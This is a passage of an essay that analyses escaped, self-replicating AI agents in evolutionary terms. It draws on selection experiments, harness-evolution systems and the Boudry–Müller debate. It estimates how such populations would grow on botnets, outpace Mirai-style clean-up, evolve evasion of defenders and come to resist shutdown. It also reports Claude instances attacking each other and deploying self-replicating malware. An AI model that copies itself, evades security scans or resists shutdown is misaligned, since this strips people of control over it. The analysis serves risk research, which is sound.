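Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers. Agents that write out their working get more sums right, but they also use more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Selection for answers that used few tokens therefore removed the working and lowered accuracy. Escaped agents under pressure to copy themselves quickly might lose other time-consuming habits in the same way, such as checking that a copy works, though no experiment has tested this.

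In the neutral condition, which had no selection, accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate and that more elaborate prompts lead to more careful answers. Such an effect would appear in the second term of the Price equation. Without this control, one might have concluded that selection caused the whole rise to 94% in the first market.

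In the first market, subtracting the neutral result leaves a 27-point gain in accuracy attributable to selection. This probably understates selection's effect, because the first market replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average, compared with two in the neutral condition, so rewriting had fewer chances to improve the prompts. In the second market, selection outweighed any improvement from rewriting and left accuracy 57 points below the neutral level. Statistical tests against the neutral runs support a role for selection in three of the four changes, but not in the first market's rise in token use.

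The lineages showed a similar pattern, with the final population descending from a single founder in eight of the ten runs with token charges and in none of the neutral runs. But even in the neutral runs, about two-thirds of the founding lineages disappeared by chance, so the loss of lineages is not by itself a sign of selection.

These results show that selection can change how agents behave through changes in their prompts, without any change to the weights. However, the experimental setup was very favourable to selection. Each new agent could enter only when another left, which kept reproductive competition (α) high. All agents faced the same problems, which removed differences in location and kept intrinsic dependence (S) high. The program also did all the copying, so agents did not have to find a machine or install anything, and a change of prompt could not damage their ability to reproduce.

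### Harnesses that people select

The market started from a one-line task that Sonnet could already do if it took enough care. Harnesses can also accumulate more complicated improvements. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Salesforce that improves an agent by editing its prompts, tools, notes and control flow without changing the model. The system proposes a small edit, runs the edited agent on a set of tasks, and archives the new version with its scores and the lessons from its runs.

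An edited harness can become the parent of later versions only if it brings a net gain without losing much of what its own parent could do. The system compares the share of runs that succeed on each task before and after the edit. The changes must add up to more than zero, and the losses alone must not add up to more than a small tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.3, and an edit raises success on one task from 0 to 0.6 while lowering it on another from 1.0 to 0.8. The net gain is 0.4 and the loss is 0.2, so the new harness qualifies. If success on the second task had fallen to 0.5, the net gain would still be positive, but the loss of 0.5 would exceed the tolerance. A model also reviews the evidence, and the system tests a promising harness again before building on it.

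DarwinX combines selection with Lamarckian inheritance, because its edits are not random. The model that proposes them may study why earlier runs failed, or compare successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same task. If no attempt has succeeded, it can study a stronger agent's solution. The system also keeps versions that are worse overall, since one may be the only version that can do a particular task. It can merge the edits of several versions into one harness, but keeps the merged harness only if it can still do everything that any of its parents could.

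The results on four sets of tests differ in how strong their evidence is. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, success with GPT-5.5 as the model rose by 7.7 percentage points to 83.2%. The system had used the same tasks to choose its edits, so some of the gain may be specific to them. On TerminalWorld, Zhang and colleagues kept 41 tasks apart for the final test. Success on them rose by 7.3 points to 68.3%, a difference of three tasks with one attempt at each. The largest gain was on WebArena-Infinity, a set of web tasks, where success on real tasks rose from 43.5% to 93.0% after the system had practised only on artificial ones.

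The process Zhang and colleagues describe is closer to animal breeding than to natural selection. They say they mean "natural selection" literally, because versions survive according to measured success and nobody picks the winners by hand. But people chose the tests and wrote the rule for picking parents, which a program then applied. A harness played no part in its own copying, so one that was useless at copying itself would have spread just as well if it solved the tasks. In an escaped population, selection would act on the number of working copies, whatever else the agents could do.

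Even so, DarwinX gives the best evidence here that a harness can accumulate many improvements around a fixed model, though this can take a lot of testing. Because a single lucky run can look like an improvement, Zhang and colleagues ran each candidate for Terminal-Bench three times per task on part of the set. They then ran the promising ones five times on each of the 89 tasks, which took 445 runs per harness.

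### What selection could add to learning

An escaped agent would find it hard to test its revisions so thoroughly. Suppose its old installation script succeeds 45% of the time, and it wants to know whether a new one succeeds 55% of the time. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it would need almost 400 trials of each script. If each trial took 28 hours, testing the new script alone would take a single agent more than 15 months.

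Learning from notes works best for faults that an agent can see, such as a missing file named in an error message. Selection can also act on differences that no agent has noticed. If several hundred agents used each of the two scripts, those with the better one would leave about 22% more copies on average, and the better script would tend to spread without anybody comparing the two. Selection could therefore add improvements that even fast-learning agents would miss.

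Selection could also act on how well agents learn. Suppose two harnesses differ only in how they tell an agent to keep notes. Both kinds of agent start with a 45% success rate and make the same number of attempts in each generation. Careful notes then raise the success rate by 10 percentage points per generation, and sloppy notes raise it by 2. In the first generation, the two kinds of agent leave equal numbers of copies. But after five generations, the careful note-keepers have grown from half of the population to about 79%.

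In the Price equation, the improvement within each line would be change between parent and copy, and the growing share of careful note-keepers would be selection. The instructions for keeping notes would be the trait under selection, even though the notes changed in every generation. But the careful note-keepers' advantage lasts only while the notes stay with the descendants of the agents that wrote them. If every agent could read the careful notes, the sloppy note-keepers would improve just as fast.

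## Lines of descent, horizontal exchange and fleets that act as one

Selection can favour an agent only if its success leads to more agents like it. Its copies must inherit the features that made it successful, and most other agents must not acquire them. Biologists call inheritance from a parent vertical. Horizontal exchange passes material between individuals that are not parent and offspring, as when one bacterium gives another a gene for antibiotic resistance. Agents could do this by sharing notes, downloading the same files or merging their models. For selection to work, lines of descent must exist and stay at least partly separate, though nobody needs to know what they are.

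### Private notes and a shared file

Imagine two groups of ten agents. In the private group, each agent keeps its own notes file and gives a duplicate to every copy it makes. In the shared group, all agents read and write a single file. An agent normally makes one working copy per round and keeps running. Before the first round, one agent in each group discovers a trick that lets an agent make two copies per round, and writes it down. The other agents in the shared group read the note at once.

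| After five rounds | Private notes | Shared file |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the discoverer's line | 243 | 243 |
| Agents in the other nine lines | 288 | 2,187 |
| Share of agents that use the trick | 46% | 100% |
| Discoverer's line as a share of the group | 46% | 10% |

The trick spreads much faster through the shared file, and the group with the file ends up more than four times as large. The discoverer's line is the same size in both groups, but in the group with the file every other line has grown just as fast, so the discoverer's share stays at one in ten. If the others read the note only after the first round, the discoverer's line would rise to 14% of the group and then stay there.

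Sharing also stops selection from favouring whatever made the discoverer good at finding tricks. Suppose the discoverer's harness contains an instruction to try several methods before settling on one. With private notes, the instruction is copied along with the trick and reaches 46% of agents. With a shared file, it stays at 10%, or falls if experimenting slows copying. If agents with the instruction average 1.9 new copies per round instead of 2, their share drops to about 5% after twenty rounds, even though the whole group benefits from their discoveries.

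Agents can still improve the shared file by adding good entries and deleting bad ones, but this is editing rather than selection, because there is only one file and it leaves no offspring. Selection might act on the entries if agents copied some more than others, as they did with the spoofing methods in the Hugging Face incident.

### How exchange breaks up combinations

A complex adaptation consists of parts that work together, and exchange between agents can separate them. Suppose a new search tool and a new installation script help only in combination, and agents with both leave 50% more copies than average. If half of those copies swap one of the two for the common version in a public store, the number of agents with the pair is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 each generation, and the pair dies out. If only one copy in five makes a swap, the factor is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the pair spreads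 while it is rare. Borrowing therefore has an error threshold, just as copying mistakes do.

Lineages don't have to be completely separate for a population to be fully Darwinian. Horses mix their genes in every generation and are still a paradigm case of a Darwinian population. But a foal gets its genes from two particular horses and resembles them more than it resembles other horses, and horses don't exchange genes with distant species such as oaks.

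Merging models would blur lineages in a different way. One common method averages the weights of two models derived from the same starting model. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin described a problem with inheritance by averaging in 1867, as an objection to Darwin, who did not know about genes. Under such inheritance, a rare improvement halves whenever its carrier mates with an ordinary partner. If fine-tuning raised an agent's success rate by 16 percentage points and each merger with an unimproved model halved the gain, only one point would remain after four mergers. Real merged models don't follow this rule exactly, and some keep skills from both parents, but repeated averaging would tend to make the weights in a population alike.

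If a developer released a better open-weight model and every escaped agent switched to it, the population would lose at once any differences in weights that selection had been acting on.

The parts of one agent could also have different ancestors. Godfrey-Smith describes a biological parallel in Pinot meunier, a champagne grape that growers have propagated by cuttings for hundreds of years. The growing tips of its shoots have three layers of cells, and a mutation in one layer distinguishes the variety from Pinot noir. A cell from that layer in a French vine is more closely related to cells in the same layer of a New Zealand vine than to the cells next to it in another layer.

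The layers of the vine stay together from cutting to cutting, so a grower can select whole vines. But an agent might have downloaded its weights, inherited its harness from a parent agent and taken its notes from an unrelated one, and its copies might replace any of these. Selection would then have to act on each part separately.

### Woese's Darwinian threshold

The microbiologist Carl Woese proposed that early life had no separate lineages. In *On the Evolution of Cells* (2002), he argued that a cell's ability to use foreign genes depends mainly on how the cell is organized. In his account, the earliest cells were so simple and loosely organized that foreign genes could alter or replace any of their parts. They exchanged genes so freely that no cell had a stable ancestry, and the community evolved as a whole.

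As cells became more complex, their parts came to depend on one another, so foreign parts were less likely to fit. Eventually inheritance from the parent cell began to matter more than exchange with other cells. Woese called this point the Darwinian threshold and thought distinct lineages formed only after it. In his account, the three main types of cell (bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes, which include animals and plants) crossed it separately.

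The name of Woese's threshold is open to objection, because genes could have evolved by natural selection before cells had lineages of their own. A gene that moves from cell to cell still makes copies of itself, varies and passes on its changes. The threshold would then mark the point where selection among cells became effective, which came later than the start of natural selection.

A single threshold is also doubtful, because genetic exchange never stopped. Bacteria still pass resistance genes to distantly related species, yet selection among bacteria works very well. *A Darwinian Introduction* says that biologists call the joining of branches in a genealogy "reticulation", and that some now consider the Tree of Life outmoded. Exchange may have declined gradually, and at different times for different genes.

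Free exchange would have spread harmful genes too. A gene that is good at getting into new cells can multiply even if it damages them, so a community that accepted every gene would have been full of parasites. Woese's account works only if the benefits of exchange outweighed this harm for a very long time.

The evidence is indirect, because these events took place more than three billion years ago. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code. Gene exchange among early cells could explain this, since a cell can use a foreign gene only if it reads the gene in the same way. But descent from one population that already had the code would also explain it.

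Woese's idea fits an agent's text files fairly well. An agent can use another's notes or scripts immediately if the two have similar set-ups. As a line of agents added tools that depended on each other's files and settings, scripts borrowed from other lines would fail more often, and agents would rely more on what they inherited from their parents. A population might then split into separate lineages even if no agent tried to keep them apart.

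Woese's idea doesn't fit an agent's weights well. The early cells he described became complex by exchanging genes, whereas the weights are complex from the start because a developer trained them. Moving a block of weights into a model with a different training history would also usually ruin that model, because weights are tightly integrated, and in that sense they are already past the threshold.

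Agents can also adapt what they borrow. An agent that finds a script for a different harness might edit it, as a human programmer would, whereas a bacterium cannot rewrite a foreign gene to suit itself. Growing complexity might therefore never cut off exchange between agents. But agents could encrypt their notes, learn to distrust strangers' files, or lose contact when defenders closed the site where they posted messages. Lineages could separate within days for these reasons, which have no counterpart in Woese's theory, and merge again just as quickly.

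### What counts as one agent

Tracing descent requires knowing what the individuals are. In Anthropic's experiment, 15 television boxes jointly ran one language model at 0.39 tokens per second. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that each box held two of the model's layers. Because a language model's layers work in sequence, every token depended on all 15 boxes, so a single box was not an agent.

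If a group like this copied itself, its offspring would be another group large enough to hold the whole model. Adding a sixteenth box would only enlarge the existing group. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) likewise concludes that a model of this size needs the whole fleet because it does not fit in one box. All this is an inference about a future replicator, because the researchers connected the boxes themselves and tested copying separately.

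What counts as one member of the population depends on the size of the model. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a one-billion-parameter model, a 768-megabyte file, on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that already controlled part of Saxton's house. One device therefore held everything, and if that model could copy itself, one device would be one member of the population. The model is a long way from being able to do so, since it made errors such as trying to switch on a garage light that does not exist.

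Counting individual devices, rather than the groups of devices that together run one instance of a model, would exaggerate the size of a population. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that a botnet as large as Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices, could run about 133,000 instances of the 26-billion-parameter model. Such a botnet would therefore hold at most about 133,000 members of the population.

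Groups would also be fragile. If each box independently had a 1% chance per day of going offline, a group of 15 without spares would have a 14% chance per day of losing at least one. Anthropic estimates that this model would need 71 to 150 hours to get a model running on a new device at the speed of these boxes. The chance that all 15 would stay online is about 64% for 71 hours and 39% for 150 hours. Spare boxes would help, but spreading the group over many homes would slow it further, since the measured speed benefited considerably from a local network.

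Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers as suggesting that autonomous replication might take the form of a "digital slime mold". Godfrey-Smith gives a real slime mould, *Dictyostelium discoideum*, as an example of a temporary collective. Its amoebae live separately in the soil while food is plentiful. When food runs short, up to hundreds of thousands of them form a slug and crawl to a suitable place. The slug then turns into an upright body that disperses some of the cells as spores.

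The amoebae can live alone, whereas a fragment of a model cannot do anything by itself. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* uses this difference to distinguish two kinds of common interest. The parts of a system have a common interest by contingency if they can withdraw from it at some stage, and by necessity if they cannot. Several agents with complete weights that cooperate for a while would resemble the amoebae, while the pieces of one model on 15 boxes have a common interest by necessity.

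Identical weights do not make a set of agents one individual. The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that all the dandelions descended asexually from one fertilization are parts of a single scattered plant, in effect "a very large tree with no investment in trunk". By this argument, a thousand exact copies of an agent would be one agent. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, for the same reason that he counts the plants from a strawberry's runners as offspring.

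Copies of an agent can also work against one another. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model attacked each other when they had conflicting objectives on a shared project.

A more useful test is whether the parts reproduce together as a whole. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* applies this test to animals and their microbes. A host and a microbe are one unit of selection only if they reproduce together, however closely they depend on each other. An agent that copies only its text files and calls a company's model over the internet would not form one unit with that model, even though the agent could do nothing without it.

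### De-Darwinization

The cells of an animal are Godfrey-Smith's model case of de-Darwinization. Besides the separate germ line, two features of animal bodies weaken selection among cells. An animal grows from one fertilized egg, so its cells start out almost identical and differ only by later mutations. Signals from other cells also control when most cells divide, so a cell's own features have less effect on how many descendants it has.

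These controls can fail, as in cancer, where cells that ignore the signals multiply at the expense of others and a tumour can evolve resistance to drugs. But the tumour's cells almost always die with the patient, while selection among whole animals continues across generations and favours bodies that keep their cells under control.

Central control of copying would affect agents in much the same way. Companies already distribute models centrally. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who explained in 2024 that tens of thousands of servers load the same Claude model file from "a frozen pristine copy". Events on one server therefore don't change the file that the next one loads.

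An escaped fleet could use this method to suppress selection among its workers. Suppose a fault makes one worker copy itself without permission, and the number of faulty workers doubles every day. After ten days there would be 1,024. If the centre knew about every machine, and wiped them all and reinstalled the master file once a day, there would never be more than two.

A central program's control over its workers would be less secure than an animal's control over its cells. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* explains that the parts of a body work for the whole because they "got stuck" in it and evolved to lose the ability to live on their own. A worker with complete weights and tools would still have that ability, and might start to copy itself again if the central program failed. Workers that held only fragments of a model would be stuck as cells are.

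While selection among the workers weakens, the fleet itself could become a reproducer. For example, the centre might send a small package of its files to a new network, where the package would set up another centre and build new workers. The package would act as a bottleneck, like a fertilized egg. A fleet that only took over more machines would be growing rather than reproducing. A fleet that accidentally split in half, with a mixture of workers on each side, would be more like a buffalo herd dividing.

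Fleets would also have to meet Lewontin's conditions, which *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* applies to honeybees. Colonies differ from one another and leave daughter colonies, which resemble their parents because they derive from the germ line of a single queen. If some colonies leave more daughters because of features they pass on, colonies evolve by natural selection, and the same would be true of fleets.

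*Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, 2024) lists the properties of a Darwinian individual as discreteness, reproduction and heredity. Fleets might not be fully discrete, since two centres could share workers or take them from each other. The environment can supply the missing boundaries at first. *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, also by Bourrat, describes a model in which environmental structure divides a population into groups and gives them Darwinian properties that they could later maintain themselves. Company firewalls might provide such structure for agents if they kept fleets apart but occasionally let a package through.

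Prieto, in *Individuality and Selection Redux*, rejects the common assumption that only individuals can be units of selection. If he is right, a loose fleet with vague boundaries could take part in selection without being an individual.

Even if fleets qualified, they might evolve slowly. Ten thousand agents in ten fleets would be a population of ten at the fleet level. Selection among them would be too weak to reliably favour any advantage below about 10%, by the rule of thumb for the drift barrier. A fleet might also take much longer to found another fleet than an agent takes to copy itself.

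### Telling a population of agents from a population of fleets

Counting variants would not show whether agents or fleets are reproducing. Suppose there are ten fleets of ten agents, and half of the agents have setting A and half have setting B. In the first case, every fleet contains five of each. If each A agent makes one copy and the B agents make none, A rises from 50% to 67% of all agents. In the second case, five fleets contain only A and five contain only B. If each A fleet founds a new A fleet of ten and the B fleets found none, A also rises to 67%. The totals are the same, although agents reproduced in the first case and fleets in the second.

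These observations would be more informative:

| Observation | Population of agents | Population of fleets |
|---|---|---|
| One agent loses contact with the rest | It can still copy itself | It makes no further copies |
| Heritable differences | Mostly among agents in the same fleet | Mostly between fleets |
| One worker finds an improvement | Its own copies have it | No other worker has it unless the centre adopts it, and then all may have it |
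| One worker copies itself at the fleet's expense | Its line grows | The centre removes it, or its line ends with the fleet |
| A new fleet appears | Agents from several lines gather there | One package from one parent fleet starts it |

The most direct test is to cut a single agent off from the fleet's centre and see whether it copies itself, which researchers could do in a laboratory. The result would need careful interpretation, because an agent might be able to copy itself but never do so while a centre was in charge. If an agent began copying itself after losing contact, that would show that central control had been holding selection back, and that the fleet could turn into a population of agents if its centre failed.

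Two fleets might also look alike because both downloaded the same public model and harness. To show inheritance, as with single agents, investigators would have to find that daughter fleets resemble their parents more than they resemble other fleets with the same downloads. This requires some way to reconstruct descent from captured copies.

The evidence could also point to selection at both levels at once. Workers might compete for machines inside a fleet while the fleet as a whole founded others, much as a tumour evolves inside an animal that is still having young. The two kinds of selection could then conflict. Selection within a fleet would favour a worker that seized half of the fleet's machines, but selection between fleets would work against that worker if the fleet then founded fewer new fleets.

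## Whether selection would carry a population to paradigm status, and how fast

Once agents, or whole fleets of them, reproduce in separate lines of descent, selection can act on them. How far it would take them is a separate matter. The argument that it would carry a population all the way to paradigm status has five premises:

1. Agents differ in how reliably they copy themselves.
2. Their copies inherit these differences.
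3. Agents that copy themselves more reliably leave more working descendants.
4. Enough useful variation remains for selection to keep working.
5. The population survives long enough.

If all five hold, copying becomes more reliable, and reliable copying then preserves every other kind of improvement. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* similarly holds that computers could succeed humans only if they replicated without any human help and kept getting better at it.

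None of the premises gives the population a goal, and selection has no foresight. Reliable copying spreads because it gives an agent more working copies now, whether or not it helps the agent's descendants evolve later. *Evolutionary Connectionism* addresses whether evolution can nevertheless prepare a population for new environments or only finds what suited past ones. In the Avida experiments, selection drove mutation rates far below the level at which populations adapted best, so a population can lose its capacity to evolve even though selection favours every step. Any movement towards the paradigm end would therefore be a side effect of selection for something else, which could also move the population away from it.

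### Testing the premises

The best-supported claim is that agents differ in how reliably they copy themselves. Success rates in Palisade's tests varied widely between models. In Anthropic's experiment, notes from earlier runs improved a small model's success rate, so agents with the same weights could differ too. Researchers started all of these trials, so the results show that differences are possible but not how large they would be among escaped agents.

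Inheritance depends on how the agents copy themselves. Hintze's tiny models passed on mutations that improved copying, but nobody has shown anything similar for large agents. If agents improvise when they copy themselves, their copies would lose most of the parent's advantage, so selection could not gradually lead them to package their set-up for copying. One agent would have to do this deliberately or by luck before its descendants could inherit the method.

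More reliable copiers don't always leave more descendants, because reliable copying can take longer. When it does, selection improves reliability only if failed attempts are harmful enough to outweigh the delay. Suppose hasty agents try to make a copy every two days and succeed 33% of the time, while careful agents take five days and succeed 81% of the time. If machines are plentiful, the hasty agents grow by about 15% a day and the careful ones by 13%, so selection favours the hasty agents. Now suppose that one failed attempt in five leads defenders to the parent, which they remove. The careful agents then grow by 12% a day and the hasty ones by 9%, so selection favours the careful agents.

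Some agents might also leave many descendants without being able to copy themselves. In Tierra, a digital world built by the ecologist Tom Ray, programs competed for memory and processor time. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter and faster programs spread first, followed by parasites that needed other programs to reproduce, and then by parasites of the parasites and defences against them. An escaped agent could similarly exploit another agent's installation script. Its number of descendants would then no longer depend on its own reliability. In Tierra, however, parasites made the population more varied.

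Selection for another task can also improve copying. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random 32-byte programs and gave those that evaluated a polynomial correctly more chances to interact with others. Under this pressure, compact, robust self-copiers that left memory free for the task emerged sooner. Escaped agents that had to earn money to survive might improve their copying in a similar way, although Richards chose both the task and the reward in this experiment.

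Successful selection reduces useful variation, because a variant that takes over replaces all the others. Very exact copying can then keep the population from changing. New variants arise slowly by chance. If one new copy in 10,000 carries a change that lets an agent leave 10% more copies, a population of 1,000 that replaces itself every generation would produce such a change about every ten generations. But the line of a single agent that leaves 1.1 copies on average has roughly an 82% chance of dying out, so a change that lasted would appear only about every 57 generations.

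Agents that rewrite their own files would produce useful changes sooner. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one uninterrupted run. If each agent in a population of 1,000 revised itself when it made a copy, and one revision in ten helped, the population would produce about 100 useful changes per generation.

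### Breeders, ecosystems and domestication

Deliberate revision would supply variation, but it might also make the population less Darwinian. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich develop this point in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would push companies and governments to adopt the most effective AI agents, and that these would tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. He based the argument on Lewontin's conditions, which he expected AI development to meet.

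Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are meek as a result. Lewontin's conditions can be met whoever or whatever does the selecting, but which traits spread depends on the selector, so Boudry and Friederich ask who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates, while today's AI systems are fully domesticated. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for killing, as people have bred dogs for fighting.

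Boudry and Friederich also place their argument in Godfrey-Smith's scheme by adding a dimension for how much intelligent agents direct evolution. In their view, the more such agents direct it, the less Darwinian it is. Agents can direct which variants arise, as when an engineer designs a change, or which survive, as when a breeder picks the parents. Boudry and Friederich think control over survival matters more.

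*Evolvable AI*, published by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in PNAS in April 2026, makes a very similar distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, lists Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve prompts by repeated variation and selection, among the existing techniques that developers control. Tierra is an ecosystem by this definition, although Ray ran it safely on his own computer.

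Boudry responds to the paper at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a magazine version of which appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Müller and colleagues think current techniques are edging closer to an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents become parents. He is right about this, and the same objection applies to DarwinX.

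The two sides disagree more about whether breeding keeps people in control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but selecting AI systems for intelligence will make them more likely to deceive people and escape. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far stronger over the decades without becoming harder to control. This comparison is not very reassuring, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can run commands on other people's machines.

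Müller and colleagues also point out that many people copy and modify open-weight models, which they think looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry calls this breeding with many breeders, as when medieval crops came from the separate decisions of thousands of farmers. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same dangerous traits.

The exchange continued in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite the tests in which AI systems copied themselves, including by breaking into other machines. They concede that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that the abilities make a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model's apparent deception does not serve its own reproduction, because its future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

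That reply would fail for an escaped population. An agent that fooled a security scan would stay on its machine and leave more copies, so deception would directly affect reproduction. Boudry accepts the general point. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape. He disagrees with Müller and colleagues mostly about whether current AI development is leading to such a population.

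### When nobody is breeding the agents

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the argument from domestication no longer applies once people lose control of copying. They call this "going feral" and agree that if AI systems competed without supervision for many generations, selection could make them fight for resources and resist being switched off.

Some effects of domestication could persist. A commenter under Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because humans made their ancestors. Agents that copied their weights exactly would keep whatever restraint training had given them. But escaped agents would come disproportionately from models whose training had failed to prevent an escape, or from people who had deliberately removed the restraint.

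Boudry and Friederich's second argument does not depend on human control. They argue that intelligent agents could plan their own evolution by explicit criteria, and see no reason why this would be blinder than breeding by humans. They ask why a superintelligent system would submit to unguided evolution when it could design its own improvements.

This argument works well for a single agent or a fleet whose centre controls every copy, but less well for a population of independent agents, because each can plan its own changes but none can decide which of its rivals survive. Suppose half of the agents adopt revisions that help them do their original task, and the other half adopt revisions that help them make copies. Both halves plan carefully, but the second leaves 10% more copies per generation. After 50 generations, it makes up 99% of the population, though no agent chose that result or had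 to want it.

Design would still reduce the role of selection. When a useful trait requires several changes that are each harmful on their own, an agent could plan them and make them together. The agent's reasoning would then explain how the trait arose, though selection might explain why it became common.

Müller and colleagues and their critics draw different conclusions from the possibility of AI systems improving by design. The institute's announcement warns that AI systems could outpace biological evolution by inheriting acquired traits and improving by design. Boudry and Friederich say that design makes the process less Darwinian. Both can be true, because a population can change faster while selection accounts for less of the change. Selection's share would depend on the agents' judgement, and would be large if they often mistook bad revisions for good ones.

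An agent might also check its copies and reject any whose goals differ from its own. If all the agents began with the same goals, these checks would keep heritable variation in goals near zero, though installation scripts and tools could continue to evolve. In a population with mixed goals, the checks would instead preserve the differences between lines for many generations, so selection would have more time to favour one line over another.

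Guarding would also have to work almost every time in a large population. Suppose the check fails for one copy in 10,000, and one failure in 100 changes an agent's goals so that it leaves 10% more copies. If we allow for lines that die out by chance, such a change would take hold in a population of 1,000 agents after about 5,700 generations, or 31 years if a generation takes two days. In a population of 133,000, it would take hold after about 43 generations, or three months.

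Selection could also gradually remove the check. If checking reduced the number of copies an agent made by 2%, a line that had lost the check would need about 690 generations to take over a population of 1,000 agents, or almost four years at two days per generation.

### How competition rises as machines fill up

A population that started from one agent would need about 17 doublings to reach 133,000 agents, Anthropic's estimate for a botnet as large as Kimwolf. If it doubled every two days, which is faster than most of Anthropic's estimates for slow household devices, it would get there in about 34 days.

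The real curve would flatten before then, because agents would increasingly find machines already taken by others. The table assumes that each agent's rate of copying falls in proportion to the share of places already taken.

| Day | Share of places taken | New copies per agent over the next two days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8% | 0.98 |
| 30 | 20% | 0.67 |
| 34 | 50% | 0.34 |
| 40 | 89% | 0.06 |

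For the first three weeks, one agent's copies take almost nothing away from the others, so reproductive competition (α) is close to zero. By day 40, a new copy can hardly start unless another agent loses its place, and most of this change happens within two weeks.

Selection would achieve little while the population was still growing. A variant that multiplied by 2.2 per round while the others doubled would rise from 1% to only about 5% of the population in 17 rounds. An early population could therefore become very large without becoming noticeably better adapted.

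### How long a takeover would take

A variant with advantage *s* leaves 1 + *s* copies for each copy that other agents leave. To take over a population of *N* agents, it has to go from one member to all but one. For 1,000 agents, the ratio of the variant to the rest must rise from 1:999 to 999:1, which is about a millionfold. When *s* is small, this takes about

2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

A 10% advantage gives 2 × 6.9/0.1, or 138 generations. At two days each, that takes 276 days, or about nine months. Population size matters much less than the advantage. In a population of 133,000, the same variant would need 236 generations, or a little over 15 months.

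A generation might also be much longer than two days. In a full population, an agent can place a new copy only where another agent has stopped or been pushed out, so generation length depends on how long agents keep their machines. The table compares two-day and 30-day generations for a population of 1,000. For the two largest advantages, the formula uses ln(1 + *s*) instead of *s*.

| Working copies compared with other agents | Generations to take over | At two days each | At 30 days each |
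|---|---|---|---|
| Six times as many | 8 | 15 days | 8 months |
| Twice as many | 20 | 40 days | 20 months |
| 10% more | 138 | 9 months | 11 years |
| 1% more | 1,382 | 8 years | 113 years |

Switching from improvised to packaged copying might bring a sixfold advantage, as in the example with 400 instructions, so selection could standardize copying within weeks. This fits the rapid improvement in Hintze's population. Later refinements would probably bring smaller advantages and spread far more slowly.

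Paradigm status requires many improvements that build on one another. If ten improvements spread through the population one after another, each giving a 10% advantage, the process would take more than seven years at two days per generation. Improvements could spread at the same time if agents combined those from different lineages. Otherwise, agents with different improvements compete, and one improvement may disappear because the other spreads.

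Boudry's essays imply an even longer wait for drives such as self-preservation. One says they would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve, and the other refers to millions of rounds. At two days per generation, 1,000 generations would take five and a half years and a million would take about 5,500 years. The larger figure seems too high because escaped agents would not have to evolve everything from scratch. A language model can already plan and describe how to avoid a shutdown, so selection might only have to make an existing behaviour more common.

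### Clean-up and the evolution of evasion

The population must also survive long enough for these changes to happen. The Mirai botnet gives some idea of how quickly people can clean up infected devices. Çetin and colleagues reported in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019) that when an internet provider quarantined infected customers, 92% of their Mirai infections disappeared within 14 days. If the rate were steady, the number of infections would halve every 3.8 days.

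Despite this clean-up, a population that doubled every two days would grow tenfold in two weeks, but one that took longer than 3.8 days to double would shrink. Anthropic's estimates for television boxes fall on both sides of this threshold, at about one to two days per new device for the 9-billion-parameter model and three to six days for the 26-billion-parameter model. Failed attempts would slow both.

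The Mirai figure probably overstates how well defenders would do against rogue agents. Restarting a device removes Mirai, but an agent might reinstall itself. Providers also have to recognize an infection before they can quarantine a customer, and not every provider would take part.

Clean-up that left some agents running would speed up evolution. Removing agents at the Mirai rate would free their machines after about five and a half days on average. If generations would otherwise take 30 days, this would cut the time a 10% advantage needs to spread from 11 years to about two. Selection would also favour agents that evade clean-up. An agent half as likely to be caught each day could take over a population of 1,000 in about five months, even if it copied itself no better than the others.

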